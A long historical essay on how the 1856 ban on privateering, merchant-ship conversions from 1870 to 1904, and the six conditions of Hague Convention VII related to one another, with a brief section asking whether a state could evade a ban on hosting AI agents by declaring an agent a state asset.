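# Converted Merchant Cruisers, the 1907 Hague Rules and the Ban on Privateering, with the Same Question Asked of State-Hosted AI Agents

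## What the 1856 ban on privateering covered

A converted merchant cruiser is a merchant ship that a state arms and takes into its navy during a war, often to hunt the enemy's merchant ships. Two agreements shape its legal position. In the Declaration of Paris of 16 April 1856, at the end of the Crimean War, seven European powers abolished privateering, the old practice of licensing private ships to raid enemy trade. In Hague Convention VII of 1907, a larger group of states listed the conditions under which a merchant ship taken into a navy counts as a warship. Between those dates, several governments planned to send merchant ships out as raiders, and critics asked whether privateering had come back under an official flag. The answer depends largely on what the powers gave up in 1856, which was less than the wording first suggests.

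### How a privateer worked

A belligerent is a state at war, and a neutral is a state that takes no side in that war. Commerce raiding means attacking or capturing an enemy's merchant ships. In the age of sail, a belligerent could do this with warships or privateers. Warships were the armed ships of its own navy, with naval officers in command and crews under naval discipline. A privateer was a ship that private owners paid for and a private crew sailed, under a state licence called a letter of marque, to capture enemy merchant ships for profit.

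According to Michael Crawford, in *The Privateering Debate in Revolutionary America* (2011), medieval monarchs first gave letters of marque, or privateering licences, to merchants whom foreigners had robbed at sea in peacetime, so that the merchants could recoup their losses from ships of the robbers' kingdom. Monarchs soon noticed that this was also a cheap way to enlarge a navy, and by the 1770s states issued the letters only in war.

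Faye Kert (2021), in *'True, Publick and Notorious'*, describes how the mature system worked in the War of 1812 between the United States and Britain. An American owner applied to the local customs officials, who issued letters of marque on behalf of the Secretary of State. The letter recorded the ship's name, type and tonnage, its owners, the number of guns and crew, and the names of the captain and first lieutenant. It was valid against one specified enemy for a single cruise of three to six months, and it lapsed if the owner sold the ship or changed the captain. At least two backers had to put up a bond for the crew's good behaviour, set at $5,000 for up to 150 men and $10,000 for more.

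When a privateer stopped a merchant ship, the privateer's officers searched the ship's papers for signs of enemy ownership. If they found any, they put a small crew aboard and sent the ship into port. A ship or cargo captured at sea was called a prize. The captors did not own it until a prize court ruled the capture lawful, and they were not supposed to touch the cargo before then. They had to show that a state of war existed, that their letter of marque was genuine, and that the prize belonged to the enemy. A judge sat without a jury and relied on the captured ship's papers and its crew's answers to a fixed set of questions, often deciding within three or four weeks. If the captors won, the court ordered a sale. After costs, the privateer's owners and crew divided the money by a formula they had agreed before sailing.

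Privateers sought profit, so they preferred weakly armed merchantmen, because a gunfight damaged the goods they hoped to sell. Kert estimates that American privateers took about 1,470 prizes in the war, compared with fewer than 200 for the United States Navy, though perhaps only one prize in three reached port. Privateering was still a risky investment, as only 27% of the more than 600 licensed American privateers made a second cruise.

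The letter of marque also separated a privateer from a pirate, who had no licence and brought his captures before no court. A privateersman who plundered ashore or murdered prisoners could hang as a pirate, but one who kept to the rules was, in principle, a prisoner of war if the enemy caught him. Kert notes that in practice only the crews of ships with 14 guns or more were treated this way, which excluded about 90% of the American ships. The state chose whom to license and its courts checked the captures, but the owner and captain decided where to cruise, what to chase and when to go home. They had no duty to attack or defend anything.

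### Five words and the states they bound

The full text of Article 1 of the Declaration is "Privateering is, and remains, abolished," in the English version that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*. The Declaration never defines privateering. That probably seemed harmless in 1856, since a letter of marque made a privateer easy to recognise. But privateering combined several features (private money, a private crew, a licence, the hope of gain, no naval command), and the article does not specify which of them a state must remove before a ship stops being a privateer.

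Neither the hope of gain nor ownership of the ship cleanly separates privateers from warships. Naval crews shared in prize money too, and the US Congress ended the practice only in 1899. A king's ship could also sail as a privateer. *The Declaration of Paris 1856* (Piggott, 1919) prints an American diplomatic note of 1856 quoting a French treatise on prizes, which says that Louis XIV often lent his own ships for privateering and sometimes kept a share of the takings. Whether a private ship could sail as a warship, and on what terms, became a pressing question with the appearance of volunteer navies, made up of private ships that owners or patriotic associations offered for naval service. The 1907 conditions were the eventual answer.

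The Declaration bound only the states that joined it, and only in their dealings with one another. The seven original signatories were France, the United Kingdom, Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire. Crawford, in an essay on American policy towards privateering, counts forty-five later accessions. Under the Declaration's terms, Britain and France could not license privateers in a war against each other, but Britain and the United States could, because the United States had not joined.

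The United States never joined the declaration, and Spain stayed out for half a century. In a note to France of 16 May 1857, Spain expressly reserved its right to issue letters of marque, according to a Spanish decree of 1898 in the papers of the U.S. Department of State. In April 1898 a member of the House of Commons asked whether Spain was a party to everything but article 1. According to Hansard, the First Lord of the Treasury answered that Spain had neither signed nor acceded. Spain acceded on 18 January 1908, and Mexico followed in February 1909.

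The membership clause became an issue in the American Civil War. In 1861 the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states, announced that it would license privateers. William Seward, the Union's Secretary of State, then offered to join the Declaration as it stood, hoping that its members would treat the South as part of a country that had renounced privateering. Britain accepted, but added that its acceptance had no bearing on the conflict inside the United States. Lord Russell, the British Foreign Secretary, explained that the Confederacy was not a party to the Declaration and could license privateers if it wished. Seward then withdrew the offer.

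Even so, the rules had some influence on states that had not joined. The United States announced in 1861, and again in its war with Spain in 1898, that it would respect the Declaration's principles during the hostilities, according to the introductory note in *Paris Declaration, 1856*, on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. In September 1914 an English prize judge, Sir Samuel Evans, called the Declaration an acknowledged part of the law of nations. Piggott thought this a short cut because it assumed that the one major power outside the Declaration agreed with its rules in substance.

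### A ban on an actor

Article 1 banned capture by privateers but left capture by warships lawful. After 1856 a French warship could still stop an enemy merchant ship on the high seas, bring it into port and ask a prize court to condemn it. The ban depended on who made the capture, whereas a ban on capture itself would have applied to everyone.

The Declaration contains rules about conduct as well as a rule about who may capture ships. Articles 2 and 3 protected enemy goods on neutral ships and neutral goods on enemy ships, except for contraband (arms and other goods that help a belligerent to fight). These protections applied whether the captor was naval or private. Article 4 required a blockade to be strong enough to keep ships away from the enemy's coast. The drafters could evidently write rules about conduct, but for enemy merchant ships carrying enemy goods they chose a rule about who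 did the capturing.

British strategy largely explains the choice. Jan Martin Lemnitzer (2014), in *'Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us'*, argues that the British government, facing a real prospect of war with the United States in 1856, was willing to grant neutrals permanent trading rights if the Americans renounced privateering in return. The United States would have relied heavily on letters of marque in any war. Britain shared the idea with France, which proposed a multilateral treaty at the peace congress.

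Good contemporary evidence supports this reading. When Portugal asked for advice about a treaty on neutral goods that the United States had proposed in 1854, Lord Clarendon, then Foreign Secretary, recommended signing only if the Americans gave up letters of marque. He thought privateering dangerously well suited to the "adventurous spirit and buccaneering habits of American citizens". John Hattendorf (2015), reviewing Lemnitzer's *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*, adds that most countries had largely forgotten privateering by then. It still mattered to the United States, which had a weak navy and one of the two largest merchant fleets in the world.

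Piggott argued scathingly that Britain had surrendered its old right to seize enemy goods on neutral ships for nothing, because the Americans never signed. That seems too harsh. A privateer on a distant cruise needed harbours for repairs and for its prizes, and Lemnitzer's earlier article, *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013), credits the Declaration with closing most of the world's ports to privateers, which ended the practice whether or not the United States agreed. The Declaration probably doesn't deserve all the credit, since Sweden and Denmark had already said in January 1854 that they would keep privateers out of their harbours.

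### The American counter-proposal

William Marcy, Secretary of State under President Franklin Pierce, replied to the invitation to join on 28 July 1856. He accepted articles 2, 3 and 4 but proposed an addition to article 1, soon known as the Marcy amendment, under which the private property of enemy citizens on the high seas would also be "exempted from seizure by public armed vessels" unless it was contraband. In effect, the amendment would have changed article 1 from a ban on privateers into a ban on anyone, including navies, capturing ordinary merchant ships.

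Marcy first argued that the ban was inconsistent. If the aim was to spare the property of people who take no part in the war, it made no sense to protect a merchant from privateers but not from frigates. He also argued that the ban favored the strong naval powers, which were offering to give up something they hardly needed. If two nations had equal trade but very unequal navies, and the weaker one had no privateers, the stronger could hold the enemy's fleet in check with half its ships or fewer and use the rest to seize the enemy's merchant shipping.

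The argument was self-interested, and American policy had moved with American interests before. A 1785 treaty between the United States and Prussia had protected merchant ships from both warships and privateers. When it came up for renewal, the American government dropped this protection because privateering was its chief means of hurting a maritime enemy. The amendment itself also faced serious objections. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval strategist, argued half a century later that privately owned cargo still sustains the enemy's war, so its private ownership is irrelevant. President James Buchanan, who took office in March 1857, suspended the talks because the amendment gave no protection against commercial blockades.

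Crawford reports that France, Prussia, the Netherlands and Italy supported immunity for private property at sea, while Britain, whose navy had the most to lose, resisted it. The United States continued to propose it for decades. At the Hague conference of 1907, twenty-one states voted for it and eleven against, with Britain, France, Russia and Japan among the eleven. The vote fell well short of general agreement, and capture by warships stayed lawful. The narrower ban on privateering had won wide acceptance largely because the strongest navies gave up so little by accepting it.

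Marcy made another argument that holds up whatever his motives were. A ban on privateers requires someone to tell a privateer from a warship, and he saw no principle for drawing the line and no tribunal to apply it. Each nation would have "an undoubted right to declare what vessels should constitute its navy". No self-respecting state would let a foreign power make that decision for it, and in practice the dominant navies would try to. He expected the attempt to cause more disputes, and harder ones, than the Declaration was meant to settle.

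### The same question for AI agents

A rule about AI could have the same structure. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers with little human direction. A state-hosted AI agent is one that runs on computers in a state's territory with that state's permission or protection, whether or not the state can command it. Suppose a group of states agreed not to host such agents, and one of them wanted to keep an agent that was already running in its territory. Its government could declare the agent an official state asset, much as a navy can enter a liner on its list of warships, and the agent could go on working as before. Can a state escape a ban that depends on who runs something by changing only that thing's official status?

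## How navies took over merchant ships, 1870 to 1904

In July 1870 Prussia, one of the original signatories of the Declaration of Paris, proposed to send private ships to war under a naval flag. It dropped the plan, but by 1904 Russia, France, Britain, the United States and Spain had all arranged to convert merchant ships into warships. The arrangements differed in who owned the ship, who commanded it, what obligations bound the crew and what the owner earned. The Declaration did not define privateering, so lawyers had little besides these differences to help them decide whether a converted ship was in effect a privateer.

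### Prussia's volunteer navy, 1870

On 24 July 1870, just after going to war with France, the Prussian government issued a decree creating a volunteer naval force and appealed to German sailors and shipowners to offer their services and ships. Lemnitzer (2014), in *'Announcing Our Withdrawal from the Declaration'*, describes Prussia's ironclad fleet as small but modern, and the French navy as challenging Britain's supremacy at sea.

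The Cambridge lawyer Higgins (1909) summarises the terms in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*. Private owners would supply the ships, which would fly the war flag of the North German Confederation, the Prussian-led union of German states. Officers and crew would join the Confederation's navy for the length of the war. They would wear its uniform and insignia, swear to the articles of war (the navy's disciplinary code) and qualify for pensions like regular sailors. Officers would receive naval commissions, with the promise of permanent ones for distinguished service. A merchant captain could therefore command a volunteer ship as a naval officer during the war and return to merchant service afterwards.

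The government also offered premiums for sinking ships, which according to Lemnitzer ranged from 15,000 to 50,000 thaler depending on the size of the vessel. This part of the scheme looked most like privateering, although it paid for sinking ships rather than bringing them into port.

The premiums were very probably for sinking French warships, not merchant ships. Higgins writes of "enemy ships" and Lemnitzer of a "sunken vessel", and either phrase could include merchant ships. But Prussia had also renounced the capture of French merchant ships, except in circumstances where a neutral ship would be liable to capture too. According to Hansard, Admiral Erskine asked the British government on 29 July about a Prussian decree to that effect, which *The Times* had printed the day before. A government that had promised not to capture these ships can hardly have meant to pay volunteers for sinking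 them. If so, the force of 1870 was designed to attack the French navy rather than to raid commerce.

France protested all the same. Neutral Britain consulted its Law Officers, the government's legal advisers, who found "substantial differences" between the Prussian force and the system that the Declaration's signatories had set out to suppress. The differences lay in the terms of the decree. Privateers sailed outside naval command, but the Prussian volunteers would have sworn an oath to the navy and been subject to its orders and punishments like its other sailors. The decree kept private ownership of the ship and a cash reward for success, but the Law Officers evidently did not think that either was enough to make a ship a privateer.

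That is a fairly strong precedent, because Britain had been the chief promoter of the ban on privateering and had good reason to object if it thought Prussia was weakening the ban. But nobody had to test the opinion against how real ships behaved, because Prussia gave up the volunteer navy.

According to Higgins, Prussia withdrew its offer to spare merchant ships because France would not make the same promise, and it abandoned the volunteer navy along with the offer. The connection is a little odd, since a navy free to attack French trade had more use for extra ships, and practical difficulties may have counted for more. Hattendorf writes that Prussia's offer followed the principle of the Marcy amendment, which Austria and Prussia had nearly turned into a working precedent in their war of 1866. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister, changed course in 1870–71 because he believed that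 France was violating the Declaration and that the violations justified unrestricted attacks on French trade.

### Russia's Volunteer Fleet

Russia's version lasted much longer. When Russia came close to war with Britain in 1877 and 1878, it had a small navy and hardly any merchant ships to reinforce it, so a patriotic association raised money and bought fast steamers to serve as naval auxiliaries. In wartime, naval officers would command them and the crews would come under military discipline. In peacetime, the ships carried ordinary cargo under the merchant flag, and the state used many of them as transports. Even then, according to Higgins, the commander and at least one other officer held naval commissions, and the crew trained for warship duties.

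Ohsol (1916), in *Foreign Legislation on the Merchant Marine*, a compilation for the United States Senate, reports that the Russian government abolished the Volunteer Fleet's company in 1883 and put its affairs under the navy minister. To settle the fleet's status, a committee then considered handing it to a private company or enrolling all its ships in the navy, but rejected both options. The fleet went to a special body at the navy department, with members from the navy, the finance ministry and the state auditor's office.

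Under a statute of 1886, the state paid the fleet 4.25 rubles a mile for seven required voyages a year, mostly between Odessa on the Black Sea and Vladivostok on the Pacific. The voyages totaled about 141,000 miles, so the subsidy for its seven steamers came to just under 600,000 rubles a year. The government renewed the subsidy in 1892 and again in 1902, when a new law put the fleet completely under government control.

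By 1904 the Russian Volunteer Fleet was further from privateering than the Prussian plan had been, because no private owner stood to gain from captures and its captains already held naval commissions. But an observer could not tell from the flag whether a given ship was a merchant ship or a warship in waiting. Russia had left the question open for twenty years, and the ambiguity had become a settled feature of the fleet. It was also convenient, since the regular route ran through Constantinople, Port Said and Aden, and foreign warships, including Russia's, could not lawfully pass through the straits at Constantinople.

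### Subsidised liners

France, Britain and the United States relied on commercial shipping companies. In France, naval officers commanded some of the mail steamers even in peacetime. The state subsidized the companies, which built the ships to plans that the French Admiralty had approved. The ships were to join the regular navy when war broke out.

Britain made its arrangements in 1887 with several large lines, including Cunard, White Star and the Peninsular and Oriental (P&O). According to Higgins, each company received an annual subsidy and in return agreed to sell or charter certain fast ships to the government at a fixed price and on short notice, and to build new ones on plans that the Admiralty approved. Half of each crew had to come from the Royal Naval Reserve, a body of merchant seamen whom the navy could call up in war. The Admiralty could also install fittings in advance so that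 a liner could become a warship quickly. The United States signed similar agreements with American companies in 1892.

These contracts changed the owner's incentives more than the Prussian scheme had. Cunard earned the subsidy whether or not war came, and a fixed price or charter fee if it did. The company received the same amount whether its former liner captured ten ships or carried coal, so unlike a privateer's owner, it did not profit from captures. Higgins thought that ships taken over in these ways were beyond doubt entitled to be treated as regular belligerents, provided that commissioned officers commanded them under the naval flag and the crews wore uniform and observed the laws of war.

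### The war of 1898

Neither the United States nor Spain had joined the Declaration, so either could lawfully have licensed privateers when they went to war in 1898. Many people expected them to, and on 25 April the *New York Times* printed "Spain to Use Privateers" beneath the news that war had begun. Neither side issued a letter of marque, which is some evidence against the idea that states adopted conversion simply to get round the Declaration.

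Spain's decree, printed in the U.S. Naval War College's *International Law Documents*, maintained the right to issue letters of marque, but provided that "for the present" the government would instead organise a service of "auxiliary cruisers of the navy" from Spanish merchant ships. These would cruise in cooperation with the navy and be subject to its statutes and jurisdiction. The decree also threatened to treat as pirates the officers of non-American ships that committed acts of war against Spain. Holland (1921), in *Letters to "The Times" upon War and Neutrality*, the collected letters of an Oxford professor of international law, took this as a warning to neutrals who might accept American letters of marque.

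We can learn more from the American converted ships, because they saw a good deal of service. Scott Wagner describes four of them in an essay on why the war had no privateers: the *St. Louis*, the *St. Paul*, the *Harvard* and the *Yale*, all transatlantic liners of the International Navigation Company. They could make 21 knots, faster than nearly every large ship in the American navy. The company owned them, navy captains commanded them, and Wagner writes that their usual civilian crews ran them. The officers and crews received prize money for the Spanish vessels they captured, and the navy returned the liners to the company after the peace.

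Severo Gómez Núñez, a Spanish artillery captain who observed the American navy's use of private ships and crews, wrote that "there can be no doubt as to this system being privateering." He was hardly impartial, but a private ship with a civilian crew taking prize money does meet several of the usual descriptions of a privateer, and Wagner himself calls the resemblance eerie.

One weakness is that the civilian crews were less typical than Wagner suggests. In a lecture he quotes, Captain Goodrich, who commanded the *St. Louis*, described her as the only one of the four liners "which did not adopt navy enlistments, and routine". On that evidence, the other three had enlisted their men, and only the *St. Louis* kept a civilian crew throughout.

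The liners that the US Navy used in the Spanish-American War of 1898 did different work from privateers. The *Harvard* spent the early weeks of the war searching for the Spanish squadron and found it off Martinique on 11 May. The *St. Louis* cut undersea telegraph cables, drove off a Spanish gunboat, helped to land an American army in Cuba and carried about seven hundred prisoners north. A privateer's owner, who invested in the hope of prizes, would have wanted none of this work because there was no money in it. The liners did it because their navy captains took orders from the fleet, and the captures they made were incidental.

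Lawyers argued about the principle at the time. Sir George Baden-Powell maintained in *The Times* that taking merchant ships into the navy would go "right in the teeth of the Declaration of Paris". Holland replied on 21 April 1898 that it would not. He wrote that Prussia in 1870, and Russia later, had put fast liners under naval officers, and he cited an 1870 despatch from Lord Granville, the British Foreign Secretary. He overstated the Prussian precedent, since Prussia had abandoned its plan, which would have relied on volunteers with wartime commissions. But his conclusion agrees with the Law Officers' opinion, and no government seems to have acted on the opposite view in 1898.

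One explanation for why neither country used its freedom to commission privateers comes from the Spanish admiral Pascual Cervera, who thought that private citizens could no longer manage modern ships. Wagner disagrees, citing the American liners and the Naval Militia, volunteers who made up nearly the whole crew of some converted ships and became fairly competent after some weeks at sea. He puts more weight on diplomacy. Spain was looking for allies in Europe, the United States wanted the European powers to stay neutral, and European opinion regarded privateering as barbarous. That seems largely right, though it gives little attention to a simpler reason. A government that could put its own officers in command of the ships had little reason to prefer ships that went where their owners liked.

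### The *Peterburg* and the *Smolensk*

A converted merchant ship first stopped the trade of a powerful neutral in the summer of 1904, five months into the Russo-Japanese War.

Treaties of 1856 and 1871 barred foreign warships from the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles, the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, but merchant ships could pass. According to Hansard's *Russian Cruisers and the Dardanelles*, four Russian torpedo boats went through under the commercial flag in December 1902 and January 1903, reportedly with no guns aboard. The British ambassador sent the Ottoman government a note about the passage on 1 January 1903, and Britain took no further action.

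On 4 and 6 July 1904 the *Peterburg* and the *Smolensk*, two Volunteer Fleet steamers stationed in the Black Sea, passed through the straits under the Russian merchant flag. They flew the same flag in the Suez Canal. Higgins writes that the *Peterburg* certainly, and the *Smolensk* possibly, hired pilots for the Red Sea as a merchant ship would. In the Red Sea they raised the flag of the Imperial Navy. According to Holland, the British government complained that the *Peterburg* had brought guns up from its hold without calling at any Russian port after leaving the Black Sea.

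On 13 July the *Peterburg* seized the *Malacca*, a P&O steamer. Lord Lansdowne, the British Foreign Secretary, gave these details to the House of Lords a fortnight later (Hansard, 1904). The ship carried about 4,000 tons of mixed cargo, including 23 tons of munitions that the British government was sending to its own dockyards at Hong Kong and Singapore. A Russian prize crew took the *Malacca* back through the canal to Port Said, put the passengers and almost all the crew ashore, and sailed on for Russia. According to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1904), the *Smolensk* had stopped a German mail steamer, the *Prinz Heinrich*, on 15 July and confiscated all the mail for Japan, and Germany was protesting too.

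What the *Malacca*'s captain had to do depended on the status of the ship that stopped him. According to the Hansard report of 28 July, the Prime Minister, Arthur Balfour, reminded the Commons that a neutral captain must stop when a belligerent cruiser orders him to, and must let its officers examine his papers. He owes no such duty to an armed merchantman. A captain in the Red Sea therefore had to know whether he was looking at a Russian warship or a Russian cargo steamer with guns on deck. A week earlier, the *Peterburg* had been presented as an armed cargo steamer.

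Britain protested through its ambassador, Sir Charles Hardinge, and demanded the *Malacca*'s release. Lansdowne mainly argued that if the *Peterburg* had been a warship when it passed the Dardanelles, its passage broke what he called "the law of Europe". If it had been a peaceful merchantman, he argued, it was intolerable that it should become a warship shortly afterwards and harass neutral trade in the Red Sea. A lesser argument was that the munitions belonged to the British government and so could not be contraband.

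Both halves of the dilemma were awkward for Russia, but they were not equally strong. The first rested on treaties about one waterway. A steamer that left the Baltic and raised the naval flag in mid-Atlantic would have broken no rule about the Dardanelles, leaving Britain with only the second half, which appealed more to fairness than to any settled rule. The Spectator argued in general terms that no power could bring ships through neutral highways as merchantmen and then suddenly make them warships. It also conceded that Britain, as the chief naval power, was not eager to insist on a view of the law that might restrict its own cruisers in a later war. Britain could hardly object to conversion itself, since it had subsidised liners for that purpose since 1887.

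Russia quickly gave way in practice. It promised to release the *Malacca*, but the ship left Port Said before the order arrived and was freed at Algiers on 27 July, after what Holland calls a purely formal examination. Two other steamers seized by the volunteer ships, the *Ardova* and the *Formosa*, were freed the same day. Russia also said it would forbid further captures by the Volunteer Fleet, treat any made before the ban reached the ships as if they had never happened, and withdraw the ships from the Red Sea. The owners of the *Ardova* and *Formosa* kept their claims for compensation.

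Holland used the *Malacca* to show how much depended on the captor's status. The owner of another British steamer, the *Allanton*, wanted the government to press as hard for his ship as it had for P&O's *Malacca*. But a regular Russian squadron had captured the *Allanton* as the steamer carried coal to Singapore, so its owner had to go through the prize courts. The Vladivostok court condemned the ship on 24 June, and the appeal court in St Petersburg did not reverse the decision until 22 October. Holland argued that capture by a ship with no right to make captures was reason enough to release the *Malacca*, whatever its cargo.

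Recognized warships could also act improperly. In the same weeks, the regular cruisers of Russia's Vladivostok squadron stopped a British steamer, the *Knight Commander*, took off the crew after a cursory examination and sank the ship without any court hearing. Lansdowne considered this by far the most serious of the outstanding cases. Nobody questioned that the cruisers were warships. Britain objected to what they had done, which even a perfect system for certifying warships would not have prevented.

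The volunteer cruisers took some time to disappear. *The Volunteer Cruisers* (Auckland Star, 1904) reported that the British warship *Forte* met them off Zanzibar in September. The *Smolensk*'s captain asked for permission to take on coal, and the *Forte*'s captain replied that he would have to ask London. Higgins records that Russia eventually ordered both ships to haul down the naval flag and stop acting as cruisers.

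### From the Red Sea to The Hague

Russia's concessions covered the incident, but neither government had conceded the other's position on whether a merchant ship could become a warship at sea. Balfour told the Commons that the Russian government had met Britain on the particular case but "I will not say upon the general principle", and in August he described the arrangement as a compromise, according to the press report *Statement by Mr. Balfour*. Lansdowne listed the status of the volunteer ships among the serious questions still outstanding.

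Both governments could accept that while the ships stayed away from British trade, but the next naval war was likely to cause the same problem on a larger scale. Russia, France, Britain and the United States all had fast merchant steamers that they planned to convert, and neutral captains had no agreed way of telling which had become warships, or when. Higgins identifies the *Peterburg* and *Smolensk* affair as the immediate reason conversion was put on the programme of the 1907 peace conference at The Hague.

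The Russian jurist Fyodor Martens, who presided over the committee on the subject at the 1907 Hague conference, asked whether the practice and laws of states allowed a belligerent to convert merchant ships into warships and, if so, what legal conditions it had to observe. After the events of 1870, 1887 and 1898, there was no real doubt about the first question. The delegates found it much harder to settle where a ship could be converted, the issue that had caused the quarrel in the Red Sea, and they did not reach agreement.

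## The six conditions of Hague Convention VII

The delegates at The Hague could not agree on where a merchant ship might become a warship, but they agreed fairly easily on what conditions it then had to meet. According to Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law* (1908), none of the seven proposals before them would have abolished conversion, although Brazil's first delegate warned that the practice might bring privateering back indirectly. The committee accepted without a formal vote that a state at war may take merchant ships into its fleet. It then voted unanimously to define the conditions, but only "in so far as the rules regarding it are generally accepted".

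The delegates who drew up the convention, dated 18 October 1907, were mostly writing down what navies already did or planned to do. Higgins reports that only two of the six articles, the third and the fifth, caused any discussion. He thought a better title would have been a convention "to secure the observance of the Declaration of Paris" on privateering. The official title, which refers to the conversion of merchant ships into warships, is a little misleading, since the articles describe the ship after its conversion and none describes how a conversion takes place.

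### Control and marks

Under article 1, a converted ship cannot have a warship's rights and duties "unless it is placed under the direct authority, immediate control and responsibility" of the state whose flag it flies. The rights include stopping and searching neutral ships, and the duties include obeying the limits neutral states set for warships in their ports.

Article 1 removes the feature of privateering that probably mattered most at sea, the freedom of the owner and captain to cruise where they liked. The state gives the orders, and a neutral with a complaint can take it directly to the government that gave them.

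Article 1 is loosely worded, and no article defines authority, control or responsibility. "Direct" and "immediate" presumably rule out control through a go-between, such as a shipping company or a patriotic association. But French is the convention's only authentic language, as lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VII) on Conversion of Merchant Ships, 1907* (1907) records, and the French word *contrôle* often means supervision or checking rather than command. When a cruiser has been out of touch for weeks, its government controls it mainly in the sense that the captain is an officer whom the navy can call home and punish. Article 1 therefore depends heavily on the articles about the captain and the crew.

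Article 2 requires the ship to carry the external marks that distinguish the warships of its country. Higgins gives the naval flag as the example. Other ships can see a naval flag from a distance, unlike the paper in the captain's cabin that gave a privateer its authority. The article does not list the marks, presumably because each navy has its own, and does not specify when a ship must show them.

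The *Peterburg* case shows how little these rules could settle by themselves. The ship had a naval flag and, very probably, a commissioned commander, so it might well have met most of the six conditions on the day it stopped the *Malacca*. But Britain complained mainly about the ship's earlier passage as a merchant vessel, which none of the articles covers.

### The commander and the crew

Article 3 requires the commander to be in the service of the state, to hold a commission from the proper authorities, and to be on the list of officers of the fighting fleet. Together these requirements exclude a captain hired by private owners.

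A commission alone would not have distinguished the commander of a converted merchant ship from a privateer. A letter of marque named the privateer's captain, so he could argue that the state had commissioned him too. But he could not claim to be in state service, and his licence did not put his name on the list of serving naval officers. The list also lets a foreign government check a captain's status without taking his word for it.

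One delegation proposed that the commander should also have to carry his commission, along with papers showing that the ship's conversion was regular. The committee rejected this. Higgins does not give the reason, but it may have been that merchant captains do not normally inspect a warship's papers, and that a special duty to produce them would have marked converted ships as second-class warships.

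But the rejection made a converted cruiser's status harder to verify at sea. A neutral captain stopped in mid-ocean by an unfamiliar steamer cannot consult another country's navy list. He can see a flag and perhaps a uniform, and papers would have given him some further evidence on the spot. Privateers carried letters of marque for this purpose, so a converted cruiser under the 1907 rules could sail with less proof of its status aboard than a privateer of 1812.

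Article 3 also sets no minimum time that the commander must have been an officer. A merchant captain who receives a commission on the morning of the conversion satisfies it, as long as the navy adds him to the list. The Prussian plan of 1870 relied on wartime commissions of this sort. The article covers only the commander, so the other officers fall under the rule for the crew.

Article 4 requires the crew to be subject to military discipline. Privateersmen signed on with the owners for a cruise and a share of the takings. A crew under military discipline has to obey orders that bring in no money, and the navy can punish men who refuse.

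The article does not require the men to enlist in the navy, however. A state could apparently keep a liner's civilian stokers and stewards aboard and pass a law placing them under naval discipline. The *St. Louis*, the American liner that kept its civilian crew in the war of 1898, would have met the condition only if that crew was under such discipline. The article does not require uniforms either, although Higgins counted them among the signs of a regular belligerent.

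### The laws of war

Article 5 requires a converted ship to observe the laws and customs of war. This departs less from privateering than the other articles do, because privateers also had to follow rules of conduct. The article's main use is probably to stop a state from arguing that an improvised warship is exempt from the rules that bind a purpose-built one.

The American delegation objected to article 5 because it thought the article unfairly singled out vessels that the United States Navy had bought in peacetime and properly commissioned. Every warship has to observe the laws of war, so a special reminder for former merchant ships might suggest that they were less trustworthy.

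Louis Renault, a French law professor and legal adviser to the foreign ministry, replied that the article was fully consistent with article 1 of the regulations on land warfare. Article 1 gives militia and volunteer corps the rights of an army if they have a responsible commander, wear a fixed emblem recognisable at a distance, carry their arms openly, and follow the laws and customs of war.

Renault's comparison shows where the sea rules came from, or at least what they resemble. A converted cruiser had roughly the same relation to the navy as a volunteer corps had to the army. But the comparison doesn't fully answer the Americans, who did not regard a ship that had been in the navy for years as a volunteer. The convention has no rule for when a converted merchant ship becomes simply a warship. It also has no equivalent of the land rule about carrying arms openly, so a converted ship could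 hide its guns without breaking any of the six articles.

A bigger difficulty is that the powers disagreed about the rules article 5 refers to. Russia's regular cruisers had sunk the *Knight Commander* in 1904 without a court hearing, and Britain considered this a serious wrong. If a converted cruiser had done the same, governments would have disagreed about whether it had complied with article 5.

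The text is unclear on whether a converted ship that clearly breaks the laws of war stops being a warship. Only article 1 expressly makes a ship's rights and duties depend on meeting its terms. Articles 2 to 6 state what the ship, its commander, its crew or its government must do. But the preamble describes all six as conditions "subject to which this operation [conversion] may be effected", which favours the view that a ship loses its warship status if any of them is not met.

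That reading seems too strong for article 5. If one unlawful act cancelled a ship's status, neutral captains could decide for themselves that a misbehaving cruiser had no right to stop them, and its sailors might lose their protection as prisoners of war because of something their captain did. Article 5 reads more naturally as a duty that comes with the status. But article 6 uses similar language, so it may not be a true condition either. The convention also has no label for a ship that fails the conditions. Lawyers would have to look elsewhere to decide whether it was a merchant ship that had acted unlawfully, a privateer or, in an extreme case, a pirate.

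### The list of warships

Article 6 requires a belligerent that converts a merchant ship to announce the conversion in its list of warships "as soon as possible". A government that lists a ship can't easily disown it later or let it raid trade while pretending it belongs to somebody else. Governments also licensed privateers officially, but a licence did not make the ship part of the navy.

"As soon as possible" is the vaguest phrase in the six articles. It sets no deadline, and a government can always say that publishing earlier would have endangered the ship. The UK Treaty Series' *International Convention Relative to the Conversion of Merchant-Ships into War-Ships* (1910) prints the French and English texts side by side, and the French is milder still, with *mentionner* (to mention) where the English has "announce". A line in an official list could therefore be enough, even if few people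 abroad ever saw it.

In a cable of 15 July 1907, the United Press Association's *Peace Conference* reported that France had suggested a stricter rule than the final one, under which each conversion would be published and neutrals notified of it. Hull connects the suggestion to the dispute over conversion on the high seas, which France wanted to permit. Britain argued that neutrals would not know when a ship that had left port as a merchantman had become a warship. France answered that a belligerent could tell them immediately by putting the ship on its official list. The final text kept the list but dropped both "immediately" and any direct notice to neutrals.

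The same conference kept a tighter rule for military hospital ships, dating from 1899, under which a state must give their names to the other belligerents before using them. The difference is understandable, since being known to the enemy protects a hospital ship but endangers a raider. It also meant that a converted cruiser could lawfully begin stopping ships before its name was published. A neutral government that checked the list and found nothing could not conclude that the captor was unauthorised.

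### Lord Reay's definitions

Lord Reay, one of the British delegates, thought the committee was starting in the wrong place. His instructions were to define a warship first, and the British government wanted a definition that would "prove sufficient to prevent the issue by any Power of letters of marque". He proposed two classes, fighting ships and auxiliary ships, and wanted the law to treat both as warships.

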